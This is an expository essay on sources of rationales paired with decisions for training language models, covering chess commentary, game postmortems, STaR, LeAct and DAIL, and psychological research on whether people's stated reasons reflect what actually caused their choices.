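A developer who only wants strong chess with explanations may not need human rationales. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) trained a model called QUEEN that plays at about the level of a typical grandmaster and explains its choices. They joined a chess engine to a small language model and taught it to answer questions about positions, using answers that a program had computed. For its first examples of explanations, they had GPT-5.6 write about 15,000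 positions and discarded any response with illegal moves or mistakes.

QUEEN then improved by analysing the positions its candidate moves led to, combining its findings into a better explanation, and training on the result. After seven rounds, its estimated rating had risen from 1782 to 2697. GPT-5.6 presumably learned to talk about chess from human writing, so found data still contributed indirectly, but nobody had to match a human explanation to a move. QUEEN equally weakens the case for using found and commissioned chess rationales to improve performance, but doesn't affect their value as evidence of how people explain themselves.

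### Players and directors who talk over a recording

Let's Play videos come closer to concurrent reports than most found data, because the player talks while making decisions. The player is also entertaining an audience, which affects what they say. Guzdial, Shah and Riedl (2018), in *Towards Automated Let's Play Commentary*, watched hours of these videos and found four main kinds of talk. The most common was reaction to the game, such as explaining why the character had just died or joking about it. Stories about things outside the game were second, playing a role was third, and whispering and other soothing noises, which some viewers find relaxing, were last.

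Only the first kind is likely to contain rationales, and much of it is about what has just happened. The players have to talk almost constantly to keep people watching, even when nothing is going on, so a developer gets plenty of speech but probably few rationales for the amount of it.

Guzdial and colleagues tested the pairing on *Super Mario Bros.* They took one frame of video per second and matched each line of YouTube's automatic transcript to the frames on screen while the player said it. Most comments spanned two or more frames. Two 15-minute clips from one player gave 333 pairs for training and 306 for testing.

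This matches speech to a picture, which isn't quite the same as matching it to a decision. A player might jump, stop and turn around during one sentence, and we can't tell from the transcript which of these the sentence explains. In chess, each move is a separate decision, and the game record lists every move. A video of a chess player thinking aloud during their own live game would provide both the decision-maker's speech as they play and a complete list of their decisions.

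The models in this experiment were very simple, and the comments they predicted had few words in common with the real ones. A follow-up, *Automated Let's Play Commentary* (2019), still treats as a future goal a full system that learns from videos and narrates new ones. An enormous amount of this material is online, but these two papers are better evidence that people can pair the commentary with the gameplay than that the commentary contains many reasons.

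Directors' commentary tracks have a similar form. The director talks while watching the finished film, often explaining why they chose an actor, a camera angle or a cut. Every remark is timed to a moment in the film, but it may not be about that moment. A director can spend a whole scene talking about how they raised the money, or about a different scene they removed. A developer would need to find the decision in the words first, then check whether it relates to what is on screen.

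There doesn't seem to be a public training dataset of film commentary tracks, even though film companies have released plenty of them since the 1980s. It's a reasonable guess that the tracks would make good training data, but nobody has tested this publicly.

### Postmortems, commit messages and decision records

Game developers often publish their postmortems, traditionally with lists of what went right and what went wrong. *What Went Right and What Went Wrong* (Washburn et al., 2016) analysed 155 of these from the trade site Gamasutra, sorting the teams' experiences by topic to identify good practices and common pitfalls. *Dataset of Video Game Development Problems* (Politowski et al., 2020) extracted 1,035 problems by hand from more than 200 postmortems, each with a link to its source document.

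Both datasets could help a developer find rationales, though neither is a collection of them. A problem such as a late change to the graphics software is often the result of a decision, and the postmortem may explain why the team made it. Pairing reasons with decisions is harder than in chess because there is no separate record of the decisions. The developer has to recover the situation, the options and the choice from the same few paragraphs that give the reasons. These collections also contain only hundreds of postmortems, compared with hundreds of thousands of annotated chess games, although one postmortem can cover decisions that took months.

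Programmers leave a more orderly record. When they save a change to a shared project, they write a commit message, which the version-control system stores with the exact lines they added and removed. The pairing is as good as GameKnot's, and public projects contain huge numbers of these messages. Some, like "fix typo", contain no useful rationale, but a longer one might explain what was going wrong, why the obvious repair wouldn't work and what the programmer did instead.

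Some teams also keep architecture decision records, which are short documents about major choices in a program's design. A typical record describes the circumstances, the decision and its expected consequences, and some list the alternatives the team rejected. This content is close to the broad definition of design rationale from the first section. These records are much rarer than commit messages, and many are in private company archives.

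### Medical case reports

Doctors publish case reports to teach other doctors about unusual or instructive patients. A report typically describes the symptoms and test results, what the doctors suspected, and how they reached the diagnosis. Unlike most chess comments, it often includes the possibilities they ruled out.

*MedCaseReasoning* (2025), by Wu and colleagues, turns open-access case reports into 14,489 diagnostic questions. Each has a description of the patient, the final diagnosis and statements drawn from the report about how the evidence led to that diagnosis. As in a postmortem, the decision and the reasons for it appear in the same document, but case reports follow a more regular pattern and end in one clear answer. A developer can therefore hide the diagnosis and check separately whether a model reaches it and whether the model mentions the same reasons as the doctors who wrote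 the report.

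## The case for adding reasons to decisions already recorded

Most recorded chess games come without notes. The third option is to keep bare records like these and add the reasons afterwards. The decisions are still real, with whatever was at stake for the people who made them.

Reasons are scarce outside chess too. *OPeRA* (2025), a dataset of online shopping, records 28,904 actions but only 604 of the shoppers' own reasons for them. *Customer-R1* (2025) uses a filtered version with 207 reasons for 5,856 actions, and treats the missing reasons as an obstacle to supervised fine-tuning.

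A developer who adds reasons to recorded decisions can replace those reasons later if methods for writing explanations improve. In a commissioned dungeon run, the story developed from the thoughts, so replacing the thoughts would defeat the purpose of commissioning the run.

Ideally the decision-makers would supply the reasons themselves, as chess players do when they annotate their own old games. But a developer can rarely find thousands of anonymous players or shoppers, so the reasons usually come from other people or from a language model.

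### Asking people to explain someone else's decisions

Some people play Dungeons and Dragons by taking turns posting on a web forum. Researchers have collected about 58 million words of these games, nearly twice what MIRI wanted to commission, but the posts don't record what the dungeon masters were thinking. In *I Cast Detect Thoughts*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022) tried to recover one part of that thinking, namely what the dungeon master wanted a player to do next. For example, a dungeon master who wants the players to find some goblins might write that something is moving in the bushes, because the players will then probably go and look.

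Zhou and colleagues paid crowdworkers an average of more than $15 an hour to label about 2,500 examples. The workers decided whether a post was steering the player towards an action and, if so, which sentence steered the player most. They often disagreed, and Zhou and colleagues describe the task as hard and subjective. A smaller model then learned from these labels to find the steering sentences in the rest of the collection. It picked the right sentence out of around ten per post about 70% of the time.

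The workers only picked out sentences. The language model GPT-3 wrote the dungeon master's intentions, based on the conversation, the steering sentence and the player's next action. Human raters judged 85% of a sample of these intentions to be proper.

Showing GPT-3 the player's next action is risky, because the dungeon master hadn't seen it when writing the post. If the player runs away from the bushes, GPT-3 may conclude that the dungeon master wanted to frighten them. The raters were onlookers too, so the 85% measures how plausible the intentions seemed to them. We don't know how many a dungeon master would have recognised. Onlookers also lack some of the facts. The people Zhou and colleagues asked to predict the player's next action from the transcript were right only about 76% of the time, perhaps because players also consider things like their character's long-term goals.

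The intentions were still useful for training. A model given an explicit intention was over 50% more likely to write a post that guided the player.

Li, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *COIG-Writer*, had people write out the whole line of reasoning. They gave 100 university students eight hours of training and a collection of Chinese texts from the web, ranging from advertising copy to martial-arts fiction. The work had three steps:

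1. The student invents a prompt that could plausibly have led someone to write the text.
2. The student writes down a "hypothetical" path of decisions from the prompt to the text. It has to cover the initial plan, structure and style, cultural references, how the story or argument develops, and thoughts about revision.
3. A consistency check looks for contradictions between the prompt, the reasoning and the text, and for steps that don't follow from earlier ones.

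Specialists in Chinese literature then reviewed the results and accepted about 70% on the first pass. The finished dataset has 1,665 texts. On average the reasoning is half as long as the text, whereas MIRI's dungeon masters were supposed to write five times as much thought as story.

One participant in MIRI's project found it harder to add thoughts to finished stories than to write both, and the students' instructions may explain why. Students have to write thoughts about revising without seeing what the author crossed out. Each step also has to follow from the last, which excludes the false starts that most writers make. The resulting thoughts describe how a sensible person might have written the text, which could be quite different from how its author wrote it.

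Li and colleagues report that this kind of data improves a model's writing. They fine-tuned a small language model on the 1,665 examples mixed with various amounts of general-purpose data, and compared its Chinese writing with that of a model trained on 20,000 general examples alone. Evaluators who didn't know which model was which preferred the first model in 36% of comparisons when it was trained with no general examples, 50% with 10,000 and 63% with 20,000.

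Li and colleagues credit the reasoning with making the stories more coherent. But some or all of the improvement may have come from the 1,665 well-chosen Chinese texts that were used to train the better model and not the one it was compared with. To separate the two effects, they would have needed a third model trained on the same texts without the reasoning.

### Reasoning as a hidden variable

A language model can write explanations far faster than a hundred students can. It can also write several for each decision, so a developer needs a way to choose among them.

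One approach treats the reasoning as a latent variable, which is something that affects the data but that nobody recorded. Let x be the situation, a the recorded action and z a possible line of reasoning. Then

p(a | x) = Σ p(z | x) p(a | x, z)

where the sum runs over every possible z. For each line of reasoning, we multiply the chance that someone in this situation would reason that way by the chance that this reasoning would lead to the action. Adding up the results gives the overall chance of the action.

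Take the invented chess game in which White traded queens and missed a winning knight move. Suppose that a player in this position can reason in only two ways, and that a model knows exactly how likely each one is:

| Reasoning | Chance of reasoning this way | Chance of then trading queens | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I'm a pawn ahead, so I should exchange pieces." | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.18 |
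| "The knight move looks strong, so I'll try to work it out." | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.24 |

The products add up to 0.42, which is the overall chance of a queen trade. A natural filter keeps a line of reasoning if it makes the recorded action more likely than it was before. We can measure this with

Δ = log p(a | x, z) − log p(a | x)

Δ is log(0.9/0.42), or about 0.76, for the first reasoning and log(0.3/0.42), or about −0.34, for the second. The filter therefore keeps the remark about the extra pawn and discards the one about the knight.

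This choice is reasonable for teaching a model when to trade queens, but wrong for finding out what the player was thinking. Given that the player traded, the chance that they had been thinking about the knight is 0.24/0.42, or 57%. That reasoning is still the more likely of the two because so many players start with it. In the original story, the player looked at the knight move first, couldn't work it out, and then traded. The filter selects reasoning that makes a decision look obvious, but many decisions weren't obvious to the people who made them.

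### STaR

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, developed an early method for getting a model to write its own rationales for known answers. They started with ten example rationales and a dataset of 9,741 multiple-choice questions about common sense, then repeated these steps:

1. The model writes a rationale and an answer for each question.
2. If the answer is right, a program saves the rationale.
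3. If the answer is wrong, the model sees the question again with the right answer marked, and writes a rationale for it. Zelikman and colleagues call this step rationalization.
4. The program removes the hints and fine-tunes the original model on every rationale that led to a right answer. The new model then goes back to the first step.

One question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. When "grocery cart" is marked as correct, the model can easily explain that the answer should be somewhere that holds groceries before you pay. Without this third step, in which the model explains an answer it has been given, it would learn nothing from the questions it kept getting wrong.

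With this method, the model got 72.5% of these questions right, compared with 60% when it trained only on the answers, and nearly matched a model 30 times its size. When adding large numbers, it was right 89.5% of the time, compared with 76.3% when it trained without rationales.

Once the hint is removed, a rationalized example looks as if the model reasoned its way to the answer, although the answer came first, as in a person's post-hoc rationalization. This does little harm with questions about grapes and grocery carts, because the rationale only has to be a good reason for a correct answer. But if the "answer" is what a person did, the model will justify every blunder, including accidental ones.

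STaR's filter is also crude because it checks only whether the rationale ended in the right answer, which a bad rationale can do by luck. This is most likely when there are few options, as when a shopper either buys something or leaves the site.

### LeAct

*LeAct* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses a finer test, based on the Δ from the chess example. Most of its decisions come from poker solvers, programs that calculate near-perfect strategies but give no reasons. A good poker strategy often mixes actions, such as folding 70% of the time and calling 30%, so there may be no single right action to check against.

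They first fine-tuned a small language model on explanations that larger models had written. Then they ran up to three rounds of the following:

1. The small model reads a poker situation with a rough description of the solver's strategy, such as "mostly fold with occasional calls". It writes eight explanations of why this is best.
2. The program hides the description. The model reads the situation and one of the explanations, and predicts the strategy.
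3. The program compares this with predictions that the model makes from its own unaided reasoning. It keeps up to two explanations that bring the model closest to the solver, as long as they do better than the unaided reasoning.
4. The model trains to write the chosen explanation followed by the solver's exact strategy. It also practises writing these explanations from the rough description, which should give it better candidates in the next round.

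In one example, the player holds a seven, the shared card is a three, and the opponent has bet. The solver mostly folds, sometimes calls and never raises. One explanation that passed the filter was that the seven doesn't make a pair and the bet suggests a strong hand. Calling still catches some bluffs, but raising would mostly make weaker hands fold. An explanation that only repeated the strategy didn't pass.

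Yang and colleagues measured how much a perfect opponent could win against each model, so lower scores are better. In their largest version of Leduc Hold'em, a simplified form of poker, their method scored 0.09. Two other models scored 0.50: one copied the solver without reasoning, and the other trained on reasoning it had written without first seeing the solver's strategy. In the smallest version, plain copying did best, with 0.003 against 0.016, because the model could memorise all 4,032 situations.

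The filter matters a great deal. In the bluffing game Liar's Dice, a model trained on unfiltered explanations for every situation scored 0.439. Two rounds with the filter brought the score down to 0.002.

The results were more mixed in a simulation of a robot arm stacking cubes, where the decisions to explain were successful attempts by larger language models. On tasks with a successful example to learn from, the model's typical attempt got worse, falling from 54% of cubes in the right place to 35%. It came out ahead only when the researchers counted the best of 64 attempts. They had no full strategy to compare with, so they used a simpler score for how closely the action matched.

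An explanation can also raise the chance of an action just by giving the answer away. To discourage this, Yang and colleagues showed the model only a rough description, and they found that explanations quoting the solver's exact probabilities scored lower on average than the others. But in a variant where the model trained on its own decisions instead of the solver's, about 94% of the explanations still repeated the solver's numbers.

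The full mathematics behind the method would also account for how likely the model was to produce an explanation without knowing the action. Yang and colleagues leave this likelihood out because it is hard to compute, and argue that including it rarely changes the ranking in their experiments. The filter in the chess example ignored similar information when it discarded the likelier reasoning because that reasoning often led to other moves.

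This hardly matters for poker solvers. A solver never had thoughts in English, so there is no true rationale to recover, and the best explanation is the one that helps the student most. But when the player is human, the method provides no way to check whether it has recovered the player's actual thoughts.

### DAIL

Many records contain some reasoning but leave out steps. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026) introduced DAIL, a method for filling these gaps, in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*. They applied it to mathematics, where experts' written solutions often contain "didactic shortcuts", steps that the writer skips because a human reader can supply them. For example, one solution relies on an angle being acute without proving it.

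One study used 417 problems that a small language model had failed to solve in 32 attempts. The problems came from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a high-school competition, and members of an online maths community had written solutions to them. Fine-tuning the model directly on these solutions made it worse, because it learned to skip steps that it still needed.

DAIL therefore has the model rewrite each solution first. The model is given the problem and the human solution, and must explain everything "as if you are solving it for the first time". The rewritten solutions are about four times as long. For models that already write long chains of thought, Mendes and colleagues build the rewrite word by word, using two copies of the model. The first copy, which isn't given the human solution, proposes each word. The second, which is given the solution, accepts the word if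 it assigns it a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise supplies a different one. This keeps more of the model's usual habits, such as checking its own work.

Filling the gaps creates a new problem, because a model given the answer can use invalid reasoning to reach it. In one case, the algebra produced a result with an irrational part, and the model dropped that part to match the known answer. Mendes and colleagues call this a rationalization shortcut. Ordinary fine-tuning would teach the model to copy such shortcuts along with the valid steps.

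They deal with it using a contrastive loss, which rewards similarity to one model and penalizes similarity to another. It involves three versions of the same model:

- The student sees only the problem.
- The teacher sees the problem and the full human solution.
- The negative reference sees the problem, the final answer and a list of numbers from the solution, but none of the reasoning that connects them.

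At each word of the rewritten solution, training reduces

KL(student ‖ teacher) − γ KL(student ‖ negative reference)

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much two sets of next-word probabilities differ. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher, and the second pushes it away from the negative reference with a strength γ, which Mendes and colleagues set to 0.1. Suppose the next word is a convenient jump to a known result. A model with only the list of results will give this word a very high probability, while a model with the full argument will usually favour another step first. The loss then makes the student less likely to make the jump.

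After this training, the model solved 63.3% of problems from the 2024 and 2025 exams within 128 attempts, up from 51.7%. With one attempt it solved 8.8%, slightly fewer than before, so the training mainly helped when the model had many attempts. The penalty helped modestly. On a harder set of 100 problems, the untrained model solved 41 within 128 attempts, a model trained to imitate the teacher without the penalty solved 44, and the full method solved 46.

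Mendes and colleagues also tried STaR's rationalization on the exam problems, and the model performed worse than it had with no training. They suggest that on problems this hard, the model can't construct a valid argument even when given the answer. DAIL has similar limits, since it did not improve a weaker model from another family.

A developer could try something similar with annotated chess by keeping a player's 20-word comment and having a model write out the thinking around it. The player's words would limit what the model could invent, which is an advantage over starting from the move alone. But an added step in mathematics only needs to be valid, which anyone can check, whereas an added chess thought could be sound even if the player never had it.

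### Whose reasons are they?

Online shopping is a better test of the idea because the decisions are human and often not very logical. Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, started with 230,965 actions by Amazon customers. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, write a reason for each action, given the web page, the action and some examples of real customers thinking aloud. They then fine-tuned smaller models to write a reason and predict the customer's next action from it.

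The added reasons improved the predictions, but by very different amounts. One model went from predicting 9.3% of actions exactly to 15.8%, while the best one went only from 16.7% to 17.3%. The best model improved more at predicting whether a visit would end in a purchase, where its F1 score rose from 0.27 to 0.34. Reasons that a model made up can therefore help to predict what people will do, as well as to win at poker or solve maths problems. Such predictions are part of what a developer interested in human decisions wants.

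Reasons added to recorded decisions may still be wrong. In one of Lu and colleagues' illustrations, a shopper browsing clothes filters the results to those with at least four stars. The accompanying reason is that the shopper wants something comfortable and so is looking for high ratings. The click suggests an interest in ratings, but it gives no evidence that the shopper wants comfort.

Lu and colleagues say they didn't intend the added reasons to reproduce what customers thought. They distinguish accuracy-oriented reasoning, which is good if it leads to better predictions, from cognition-oriented reasoning, which is good if it matches the person's thinking. For the second kind, they recommend training on real think-aloud recordings.

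Sometimes the prompt gives the model the reason in advance. *Shop-R1* (2025) has a language model explain each of a shopper's actions, and its prompt states that leaving the site means "you didn't find any desired product". A real shopper might have left because the phone rang, or because they only wanted to check a price. A single fixed reason could be wrong for many visits, since 27,433 of the 31,865 visits in Lu and colleagues' data ended without a purchase.

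A model may also predict people best by describing them from the outside. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) trained models to reason about what someone would do next on their devices. Much of the reasoning describes the person's habits. For a user who spends nearly all their phone time on paid surveys and email, the reasoning is that this person habitually completes surveys and so will probably click "Next". That habit is a sensible basis for a prediction, but few people would click "Next" for that reason. The reasoning made the predictions more accurate, but the paper leaves for future work the question of whether it is faithful.

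A developer could test this directly with the 604 reasons in OPeRA by hiding them from a model, having it explain the same actions, and checking how often its reasons matched the shoppers'. Lu and colleagues used this dataset to test predictions of shoppers' actions. Adding reasons raised accuracy from 32% to 35%, but they didn't compare a model's reasons with the shoppers' own. Even perfect agreement would only show that the model can predict the reasons shoppers give, and those reasons can be mistaken.

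## Do people's stated reasons match what made them decide?

A shopper who says she bought a coat for its good reviews may have bought it because it came first on the page. Asking her again won't show whether it did, but an experimenter can show the same coats to many shoppers, vary which one comes first, and see whether the order changes what they buy. If it does, the order is one cause of their choices, and the experimenter can check whether the shoppers mention it.

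A stated reason can fail this test in two ways:

| | The person names the factor | The person doesn't name it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **The factor changed the choice** | Correct | A real cause left out |
| **The factor made no difference** | A false cause invented | Correct |

Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, similarly distinguish thoughts that people fail to report from thoughts that they report but never had. They consider invention the more serious error, because a researcher will analyse the invented thoughts as if they were real. Invented causes are also worse for training a model, because they teach it something false about how people decide instead of just leaving its knowledge incomplete.

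This test can tell the experimenter how often the order mattered across a group of shoppers, but not which shoppers it influenced, because each shopper can make the choice for the first time only once.

### People who named the wrong cause

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before they choose. Nobody gave the position as a reason, and when the interviewer suggested it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

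In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The expected answer was Tide. Across eight questions of this kind, learning a relevant pair doubled the average share of students who gave the expected answer, from 10% to 20%. Students explained their answers with remarks like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, though nearly all the students could still recite them.

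About a third agreed that the pairs had probably influenced them once the experimenter raised the idea, but this is poor evidence of insight. Suppose 20 out of 100 students who learned a pair say Tide, compared with 10 out of 100 who didn't. The pair then accounts for about 10 answers, so about 10 students should credit it if they know what influenced them. In the real data, the number who credited a pair ranged from zero, despite a real effect, to 244% of the number it had influenced. For some words, then, far more students reported being influenced than could have been.

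Nisbett and Wilson also found people inventing causes. Students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting the description made no detectable difference to how moving students found the scene, but 86% of those who read it said it had added to the effect. Other students watched a film while a power saw ran in the corridor. The noise didn't lower their ratings of the film, but 55% said it had.

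People made both errors at once in a much older experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach both, and asked people to tie them together. When they got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions. Some people had also seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, which helped nobody. All of them credited the twirling and denied that the swinging cord had played any part.

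One of Maier's subjects, a psychology professor, explained that he had thought of swinging across a river and pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Most of the others said something like "It just dawned on me." Neither kind of answer mentioned the hint, though a developer collecting rationales would be tempted to keep the professor's and discard the rest.

### Do deciders know more than onlookers?

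Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain a decision by judging what would plausibly cause it, rather than by remembering how they made it. Someone who enjoyed a party says they liked the people there, because that is why people generally enjoy parties, though they might first check that their worst enemies weren't present. If this is right, an onlooker with a description of the situation should explain a decision as accurately as the person who made it.

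Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a job application for a post at a crisis centre. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee at her interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how each fact had influenced them. Onlookers, who never saw the application, predicted the effects. In the table, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relationship.

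| Quality | Readers' reports compared with the real effects | Readers' reports compared with onlookers' predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Likability | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers correctly identified what had influenced their ratings of intelligence, but the onlookers guessed those influences just as well, since people expect good credentials to make someone seem intelligent. For the other qualities, the readers' reports were nearly useless for identifying the actual influences, yet they still agreed closely with the onlookers' guesses. If this were true of decisions in general, a developer would have little reason to prefer a chess player's own explanation of a move to a forum commenter's.

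Critics soon replied that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that several of the studies used inappropriate statistical tests. When the critics reanalysed the job-application experiment, they found clear evidence that the readers had access to their own mental processes. They recommended studying when people have such access instead of arguing about whether they have it.

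Nisbett and Wilson conceded some weaknesses. They had chosen situations where they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions of what would influence people were no better than their subjects' reports. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. A student who cited their mother's use of Tide may have been naming a more important cause than the word pair.

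The last pair of stockings might really have felt smoother to a shopper because she touched it last. "It felt smoother" would then be an honest account of her motivating reason, even though the pair's position caused the feeling. A developer should keep her answer if the model is meant to reproduce what shoppers think, but needs to know about the position to predict what they will buy when the shop rearranges the table.

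### Explaining a choice nobody made

In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed people two faces, asked which was more attractive, and asked them to explain their choice while looking at the face they had picked. On some trials, the experimenter had secretly swapped the faces. People often failed to notice and explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected. Researchers have since found this effect, known as choice blindness, in economic decisions, political preferences and moral judgments, according to *People confabulate with high confidence*.

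These explanations can't be memories of the reasons for the choice, because the person chose the other face. They may still contain truths about what the person likes. The experiment shows that people can explain a decision fluently without remembering it, so a developer can't rely on fluency as a sign of truth. It doesn't show that people invent their reasons when nobody swaps the faces.

The title *People confabulate with high confidence when their decisions are supported by weak internal variables* suggests that confabulation is worst when people have little basis for their choice. If so, the least reliable rationales would be those for close decisions, which are probably the ones a developer can learn the most from.

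Choice blindness also suggests a risk in pairing decisions with reasons collected later. If a faulty program shows a player a move they didn't make in an old game and asks why they made it, they may well give a reason.

### Knowing how it turned out

Most people who explain a past decision know what happened next. Baruch Fischhoff studied the effect of this knowledge in 1975. He had people read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas, and estimate how likely various outcomes had been. He first told some readers how the event had supposedly ended. They rated that outcome as more likely than other readers did, even when it was false, and changed their minds about which facts were relevant.

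In a second experiment, Fischhoff asked people who knew an outcome to judge how likely it was as if they didn't know it. They still rated it as more likely than they would have without knowing. This tendency is called hindsight bias, and people are largely unaware of it.

Teams write postmortems after they know the outcome, which can change how they remember their decisions. Suppose a studio adds an online mode to its game six months before release, the servers fail, and the reviews are terrible. The team may write that the schedule was always too short, and sincerely remember thinking so. If the servers had held up, the same people might have remembered taking a calculated risk. Either account could contain good advice for other studios, but neither is reliable evidence of how the team weighed the risk at the time.

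A decision record that the team wrote before release would be much better evidence than a postmortem written once the outcome was known. A chess player's notes on a finished game have the same weakness as a postmortem, because the player knows who won. A player who has since checked the game with an engine also knows which moves were mistakes.

### Which reports can we trust?

Nisbett and Wilson agree with Ericsson and Simon on quite a lot, although Hurlburt (1990), in *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend*, treats their debate as typical of polarized views on introspection. Ericsson and Simon accept that the subjects in these experiments gave inaccurate reports, and argue that the experimenters asked them about things they had never attended to.

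Ericsson and Simon's theory is that people can report what they are attending to because it is in short-term memory, the small store that holds current thoughts. The shoppers presumably gave no thought to the position of the stockings, so they had no memory of it to report. When the interviewer asked for a reason, they had to work one out. Ericsson and Simon divide reports into three levels, according to how much extra work they require:

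1. At Level 1, people say words or numbers that are already in their heads, such as a running total.
2. At Level 2, they put a thought into words that wasn't verbal to begin with, such as a mental picture of a chess position.
3. At Level 3, they have to select certain thoughts or generate new ones. Drivers who must report every hazard they notice are selecting, and people who must give motives for their actions may have to generate them.

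Ericsson and Simon expect the first two levels of report to leave people's thinking much the same, because people giving them express what they are already attending to. A Level 3 request can change the thinking or produce a guess. "Say whatever you are thinking" is a request for the first two levels, and "Explain why you traded queens" is a Level 3 request. The player in the invented game might answer the first request with "Four minutes" and the second with a principle about endgames.

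Ericsson and Simon also distinguish questions about one occasion from questions about many. Experimenters often ask at the end of a long session, "How did you do these tasks?" By then, people remember little about any single attempt, and practice may have made some steps automatic. They can easily answer from a general idea of how they work instead.

They suggest a way to judge reports without changing the situation. Someone who says yes when asked if they broke a problem into smaller goals could be guessing. If they name specific goals that make sense for the problem and fit other evidence of how they solved it, they probably remember them. The other evidence is essential because a report can be specific but inaccurate, like the professor's report about monkeys. In online chess, the clock could provide some of this evidence. A player who claims to have spent a long time calculating a knight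 move should have used a lot of time on that turn.

### Does thinking aloud change the decision?

What people say while making a decision would be much less useful if saying it changed the decision. In 2011, Fox, Ericsson and Best combined the results of 94 studies and found no evidence that asking people to think aloud changes their performance. Asking them to describe or explain their thoughts tended to improve it.

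There may be exceptions to this average. Russo and colleagues had 24 students do four tasks and compared their results when thinking aloud with their results when working silently. In one task, the students had to pick which of two gambles had the higher average payoff. For example, given a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30, the correct choice was the second, which averages about $2.32, compared with $2.21 for the first.

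| Task | Change in accuracy when thinking aloud | Change in time taken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing between gambles | 20 percentage points higher | 22% longer |
| Adding three-digit numbers mentally | 14 percentage points lower | 7% longer |
| Solving anagrams | No significant change | 44% longer |
| Completing visual patterns | No significant change | 7% longer |

Talking may have interfered with the mental addition because the students also had to hold partial sums in memory. With the gambles, they may have calculated more carefully because someone would hear their mistakes. Ericsson and Simon's theory gave no reason to expect a change in accuracy on the gambles, and it suggested that talking might cause problems with the visual patterns. Russo and colleagues therefore recommend comparing talkers with a silent group every time. More accurate choices would be useful to a developer who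 wants a stronger model, but they would mislead one who wants to know how people choose when nobody is listening.

Students in the same experiment also solved problems silently and reported their thoughts immediately afterwards. When they could see only their answers, they made an average of 4.6 statements for the visual patterns, down from 17.7 when thinking aloud, and 7.6 for addition, down from 10.1. But when they could see the original addition problem again, they averaged 13.3 statements, more than when thinking aloud. Russo and colleagues interpret the extra statements as a sign of fabrication, since anyone looking at a sum can work out what they must have thought. Some could instead be real memories that people had no time to voice while adding.

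Players who annotate their own games are in a similar situation. With the moves in front of them, they can easily work out a sensible reason for each one, and they may be doing so days later rather than seconds later.

### Thinking aloud on a large scale

Early think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants because researchers had to transcribe and code every recording by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded 640 people online as they played the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. Given 1, 2, 3 and 4, for example, a player can multiply them all together.

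The procedure ran with little human help. Software checked every 20 seconds whether each person was talking enough and prompted those who weren't. The speech-recognition model Whisper transcribed the recordings, and a language model turned each transcript into a map of the calculations the player had tried, in order. Two of the researchers coded 50 attempts by hand, which took an average of eight and a quarter hours per researcher. At that rate, coding all 4,947 usable attempts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did it in less than two hours for $74, though it agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other.

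Another 60 people played without being asked to talk. They solved 53% of their problems, compared with 49% for the talkers on the same problems, a difference that could be due to chance. The talkers took an average of 125 seconds, compared with 118 for the others, and that difference is probably not due to chance. Both groups tended to find the same problems hard, so there was no sign that talking had changed how people approached them.

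This experiment shows that a developer can commission think-aloud recordings from hundreds of people, at least for a short puzzle. A developer who only wants training text could use the transcripts without the maps. But thinking aloud doesn't guarantee a complete record. Wurgaft and colleagues discarded 1,240 of 6,400 attempts because the players had said nothing relevant, despite the instructions and reminders, and there is no way to recover what those players thought.

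### People who knew what had mattered

Recent evidence suggests that people can also report some reasons accurately after the decision. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as its size, its kitchen and the traffic nearby. Afterwards, people rated how much they had cared about each attribute.

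To check these ratings, Morris and colleagues needed to know how much each attribute had really mattered. A simple model gives each home the value

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

where each x is how much of an attribute the home has and each w is the weight the person puts on it. Suppose someone gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20, and ignores everything else. A large home with a poor kitchen might score 0.9 for size and 0.1 for the kitchen, for a value of 0.695. A smaller home with a good kitchen might score 0.4 and 0.9, for a value of 0.48. This person takes the larger home. After 100 choices, a program can work backwards to the weights that best fit them. If this person then claims that the kitchen mattered most, the program's weights will contradict them.

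Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as looking at one attribute and ignoring the rest. They say that studies from the 1970s and 1980s, including Nisbett and Wilson's, wrongly assumed that everyone weighs all the attributes in full. Only 40% of people did so in Morris and colleagues' experiments. An honest person who used a shortcut could therefore have looked inaccurate in the older studies.

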